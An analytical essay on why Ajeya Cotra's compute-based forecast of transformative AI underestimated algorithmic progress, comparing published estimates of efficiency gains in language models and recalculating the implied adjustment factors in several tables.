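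Scott Alexander published the best-known assessment on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in February 2026. He compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's estimates, which use data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3.0×. By Alexander's figures, they expected total effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, and measured growth was 10.7×. He thinks they were close on spending and the price of computation, ignored the growing length of training runs, and badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

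Effective compute grew by 1.03 OOM a year instead of 0.56, a shortfall of 0.47. The mistake about algorithms explains 0.36 of that, or about three-quarters. The remaining 0.11 is a factor of about 1.3 a year, close to the missing term for longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027.

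Alexander's figure of 3.6× for the expected total may be a mistake, because he gives the same number for Epoch AI's estimate of physical compute alone. Davidson's online model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5× a year. At 2.5×, the shortfall is 0.63 orders of magnitude, and the algorithms' share drops to a little under 60%.

The 1.3× given here for Davidson comes from the default settings of his online model, which were slower than his written estimate that software efficiency doubled about once a year. In those settings, research inputs grew by 18% a year plus population growth, and each doubling of inputs gave 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Efficiency therefore grew by about 1.18^1.25, or 1.23×, a year, and slightly more with population growth included.

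Alexander took his comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch AI's newer estimates into Davidson's model. To get 3× a year, Crox raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4× a year and kept the same returns (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0). He also lowered the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based the new figure on his guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate of the distance from there to full automation.

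| Settings | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035. Alexander attributes that date to Epoch AI's numbers, but faster growth by itself moved the model's date by only five or six years, and algorithms accounted for a little over half of the extra growth. The lower compute requirement moved the date by eight years. That reduction is a level factor of almost four orders of magnitude in the optimistic direction, and it comes from a guess about how much research AI could already do.

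### How much of Cotra's error came from the adjustment?

Cotra's typical halving time was about 30 months, which is 0.120 OOM a year. ImageNet's 16 months, unadjusted, is 0.226, and 3.0× a year is 0.477. The shortfall therefore has two parts:

from the adjustment: 0.226 − 0.120 = 0.106 OOM a year, or 30%

from the choice of series: 0.477 − 0.226 = 0.251 OOM a year, or 70%

This split depends on the order of the corrections. If Cotra had known the language-model halving time of 7.6 months and still multiplied it by 30/16, or about 1.9, she would have used a halving time of about 14 months. That closes less than 40% of the gap, and dropping the factor would then close the remaining 60% or so. The factor matters more in this order because dividing by 1.9 reduces a fast rate of progress by more than a slow one. The 30% is the better figure for what Cotra could have gained by dropping the factor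 in 2020, because nobody had yet published the language-model estimate. The 60% figure applies to a forecaster who adopts the newer data today but keeps the old factor.

The correct adjustment factor is the measured halving time divided by the halving time on the narrow benchmark. For the 16-month halving time from the ImageNet series, it is 7.6/16, or about 0.5. For the nine-month halving time that Erdil and Besiroglu published in 2022, it is about 0.8. Both factors are below 1, so Cotra was wrong to lengthen the halving time. A forecaster who used the nine-month figure without adjusting it would have been nearly right.

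Epoch AI's poll of its own researchers also underestimated progress. A rate of 3.0× a year is 1.19 times the vision rate in its Direct Approach model, but the researchers' median estimate of that multiplier was 0.66. Their distribution gave about a 12% chance to a value at least this high. The superforecasters' figure of 1.6 years for ImageNet was two and a half times too long for language models, and the factor of 1.7 in Hadshar's robustness check would have made it more than four times too long.

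### The ceilings were part of the error

Alexander believes correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. That probably overrates the rest of her model, because she also capped the total gain from algorithms at 2 to 5 OOM. Starting from 2020, progress at 3.0× a year reaches a cap of 2 OOM in early 2024 and a cap of 3 OOM in 2026, and four of her six anchors have caps of 3 OOM or less.

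The simplified copy of her model gives a rough idea of the effect. With her 2022 figures for spending and hardware, and with algorithmic progress counted from 2025, the results for 2040 are:

| Algorithmic progress | Probability that the compute is attainable by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Cotra's halving times and ceilings | 35% |
| 3.0× a year, Cotra's ceilings | 43% |
| 3.0× a year, no ceilings | 71% |

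Making progress nearly four times faster adds only eight percentage points while the ceilings stay in place, so correcting only the halving times barely changes the forecast. Removing the ceilings adds another 28 points. Some limit must exist, though, so the last row is too high for anyone who thinks algorithms have little room left to improve.

Alexander claimed in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's date would still have been far too late if she had rounded ImageNet's rate up instead of down. Dividing 16 months by 1.9 gives 8.4 months, or about 2.7× a year, which is close to Epoch AI's figure, so her rate would have been nearly right. Her date would still have been late because of the ceilings and the compute requirements.

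### Where threefold a year comes from

All of the arithmetic so far treats 3.0× as the truth. The number matches a well-known estimate for pre-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, including Wikipedia articles. They extended the approach that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for vision. Leaving out a constant for the error that no model can remove, their equation is

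loss = *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

where *N* is the effective size of the model and *D* the effective amount of training text. Both grow exponentially with the publication date, even if the physical quantities stay fixed, and the speed of that growth is the algorithmic progress. Training compute is proportional to model size times text, so the two speeds add. If *T* is the time in which each effective quantity doubles,

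1/*T*(compute) = 1/*T*(size) + 1/*T*(data)

If better algorithms doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This equals growth of about 2.7× a year, which people usually round to 3×.

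The paper's first author, Anson Ho, has since discussed the paper's weaknesses in an essay published by Epoch AI. The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If it were nine times slower, halving would take over six years, and Cotra would have been too optimistic.

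A comparison in a reader's comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows why the assumption is doubtful. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning while using roughly a tenth of their compute. Better training text may explain much of that. Whatever the cause, the older model was more efficient, and the tenfold difference between laboratories equals about two years of progress at 3× a year.

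A recalculation with updated data also widened the confidence interval, to between 1.5× and 64× a year. The slow end corresponds to a halving time of about 20 months, longer than ImageNet's 16, so this study does not rule out an upward adjustment. But 20 months is still shorter than Cotra's shortest halving time of 24 months.

Two other estimates near 3× don't confirm the adjustment, because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, compared open models, removed the effect of falling hardware prices and got about 3× a year. Steve Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this is the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality, not of training it. He thinks most of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train small models on the outputs of ever better large ones. A forecast of when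 someone can afford to train TAI needs the rate at which training costs fall.

The other is a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said progress had probably sped up a lot since his team's 2020 paper, which found the ImageNet rate of 1.68× a year. He started from the same number as Cotra but adjusted it in the opposite direction, by an implied factor of 0.4. Byrnes doubts the result, since 4× a year for seven years comes to about 16,000×. He suspects that Amodei counts the work of making full use of newer chips as algorithmic progress. If so, a forecaster who also counts the chips counts the same gain twice. One reader replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, which need not have held for seven years.

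### Stitching benchmarks together

Text prediction misses what developers add after pre-training. Benchmarks capture more of it, but each one saturates quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

where *α* depends on the benchmark. Because many models took several of the same tests, the 1,324 available scores are enough to link an old, easy benchmark to a new, hard one. A second equation relates capability to training compute *F*:

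*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the software. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences between those models mostly reflect compute. With *k* known, they could work out *b* for every other model and see how fast it rose at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year, and the average *k* was 0.168, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by

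e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year

That is a halving time of 4.6 months. The weak point is *k*, which depends on only four models from each generation.

| Llama generation used | *k* | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× |

If extra compute adds little capability, more of the improvement must come from better software, which is why the low *k* for Llama 3.1 gives such a high rate. The researchers were suspicious of that value but had no strong reason to drop it. They got about 9× a year when they looked only at the models with the best software of their time, instead of the most capable ones.

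Some of the difference between 3× and 6× may be real acceleration. In the same data, the capability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Growth in compute could explain part of this acceleration, and so could reasoning models, which arrived a few months later. The average rate over 2020 to 2025 may therefore be too low for the present and too high for the first years of Cotra's forecast.

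Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is higher still, at 10× a year with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, because he includes all training after the first phase. He warns that the number might change from day to day. He also notes that it would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart and whose designs are not very different. Better training data probably explains a lot of the gain, and some comes from designs whose advantage grows as developers scale them up, but Ho isn't sure that these account for all of it. As a simpler check, he compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI that took about the same compute to train. The newer model's much better score on a test of general knowledge implies an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year.

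### Catching up is easier than going first

MIRI's estimates are the fastest. It draws one trend line for each level of capability, through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is a 16× reduction in compute per year, and a weighted mean is about 60×.

MIRI uses the term catch-up progress for the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is the equivalent fall for capabilities that no model has yet reached. The two can differ a great deal, mainly because of distillation. Epoch AI explains that distillation lets a developer reach an existing capability with less compute, but doesn't let them reach a higher capability with the same compute as the largest training run so far. Distillation would therefore do little to help develop the first transformative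 system.

The ImageNet series also measures catch-up progress, because it tracks how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. But those networks did not learn from AlexNet's outputs, so the main reason for treating catch-up progress separately doesn't apply to them. Distillation can't explain all the catch-up progress in language models either, since the Rosetta Stone estimates exclude models known to be distilled and still come to 6× and 9× a year.

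The method also has a statistical problem, because most lines go through only a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that one capability level produced a rate of 30,000× a year. In another case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Taking the median across levels reduces the effect of such outliers, which makes 16× more credible than 60×. MIRI expected about 20× overall for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, the bottom of which is slower than the 2024 estimate for pre-training.

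### A reading on which Cotra was about right

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, reached a much lower number by estimating the gains from specific innovations. He set aside the Transformer and asked how much the core learning algorithm had improved since 2018. Mixture-of-experts designs contributed perhaps 3×, a group of smaller changes less than 1.5×, and tricks that earlier studies had missed perhaps another 2×. These multiply to less than 10× in about eight years, or roughly 30% a year.

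Cotra's rate in Alexander's comparison was 30% a year, the same as Byrnes's. The two rates are comparable because her halving times covered only steady improvement in architectures and learning algorithms, which is close to what Byrnes counted. On that definition, the right factor for ImageNet would have been about 2, and her upward adjustment was sound.

The low estimate is shaky, however. Byrnes had put the gain at 3× to 5× in the first version of his post and raised it after readers objected. One of them listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that were not tested in the experiments Byrnes relied on, and claimed that a single new optimiser was worth about 2×. Byrnes also deliberately excludes better data, longer context windows, more efficient use of chips, and everything developers do after pre-training. He considers these important but puts them in a different category.

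Gains from better data mostly belong in a compute-timeline model. The model depends on the total fall in the compute required, so the forecast date is the same whether the saving comes from better network design or cleaner text. Cotra may therefore have been right about the kind of progress she described and still have used too slow a rate for her model.

Byrnes's check on his own numbers shows how much the definition matters. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a small open project, for $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might break down as follows:

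6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

A compute-timeline model accounts for hardware separately, and better use of chips doesn't change the number of operations. Excluding both leaves a 40× reduction, or a halving time of 16 months, exactly the ImageNet figure. Counting only learning algorithms, the halving time is 36 months, the same as Cotra's for the short-horizon anchor. Neither number deserves much weight, because the breakdown is guesswork and GPT-2 is a low bar by current standards. But the same pair of models supports an adjustment factor of 1 if gains from data are counted and 2.25 if they aren't.

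### The right factor under each estimate

For each vision series, the table gives the adjustment factor that would have produced the measured halving time. The last column gives the share of Cotra's shortfall that she would have avoided by leaving ImageNet unadjusted.

| Estimate | Yearly multiple | Halving time (months) | Factor on 16 months | Factor on 9 months | Share due to the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
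| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3× | 32 | 2.0 | 3.5 | No shortfall |
| Byrnes, nanochat with data | 1.7× | 16 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 97% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× | 10 | 0.65 | 1.2 | 46% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 8.4 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 34% |
| Epoch AI, as used by Alexander | 3.0× | 7.6 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 30% |
| Amodei | 4× | 6 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 22% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 16% |
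| Ho's best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 12% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.9 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 9% |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60× | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6% |

The third row uses Epoch AI's conversion of the scale-dependence experiments into a yearly rate, which holds only for training runs of that size.

The factor falls about fifteenfold from the top row to the bottom. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about what to count. The top row covers only learning algorithms, the middle rows add more of training, and the bottom two add whatever a follower gains from the leaders. The rows from 2.7× to 10× seem the most suitable for dating the first transformative system, because they include most of the savings a leading developer could use and don't depend on copying. These rows give a factor of about 0.2 to 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.4 to 0.9 on the nine-month series, so the case for a large downward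 correction depends on starting from the older data.

But none of these rates measures progress towards TAI. The pre-training estimate measures progress in predicting Wikipedia text and similar material. The stitched benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and are far from covering the full range of economically useful work, according to the paper that presents them. Every estimate also concerns a level of ability that some model has already reached. Cotra worried that compute savings measured this way might carry over only partly to a transformative model. Language models are still a proxy in that sense, though a closer one than image classifiers.

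The measurements therefore don't rule out her 30 months, but that figure seems unlikely to be right. It would require progress towards TAI to be four times slower than the rate measured for language models (7.6 months), or eight times slower than Ho's best guess. That is a much bigger allowance for imperfect transfer than she made when extrapolating from ImageNet, and it would have to apply to systems that already do a good deal of paid work.

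### What Cotra could have known

In its essay, Epoch AI agrees with Alexander that underestimating software progress may have made Cotra's timeline more than a decade too long. She had warned readers about this part of her model and expected many of them to change the value. They could then rerun the forecast with their own value, an option most forecasters of the time did not offer.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the mistake wasn't innocent and that social pressure had more or less settled the conclusion in advance. The reader thought that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, another input would have been adjusted to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that only one usable study existed in 2020, so Cotra had little freedom to choose the number. The reader answered that her 2022 update had shortened her timelines through about five other changes,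 so the model had plenty of room to produce an earlier date. Both points are fair. Cotra did have freedom, mostly in setting the compute requirement, but that doesn't show that she used it to reach a conclusion she had already chosen.

However, Alexander's defence leaves out Hernandez and Brown's finding, in the same study, that the compute needed for translation halved every six months between 2014 and 2017. Translation was much closer than ImageNet classification to what language models do. A forecaster starting from that rate would have had to multiply the halving time by about 1.3 to reach 7.6 months, so an upward adjustment would have been correct. Cotra had reasonable grounds for preferring ImageNet, because its trend line had six points while the translation rate came from comparing just two systems. One of them was the Transformer, and in 2020 it was hard to know whether the field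 would see another advance like it.
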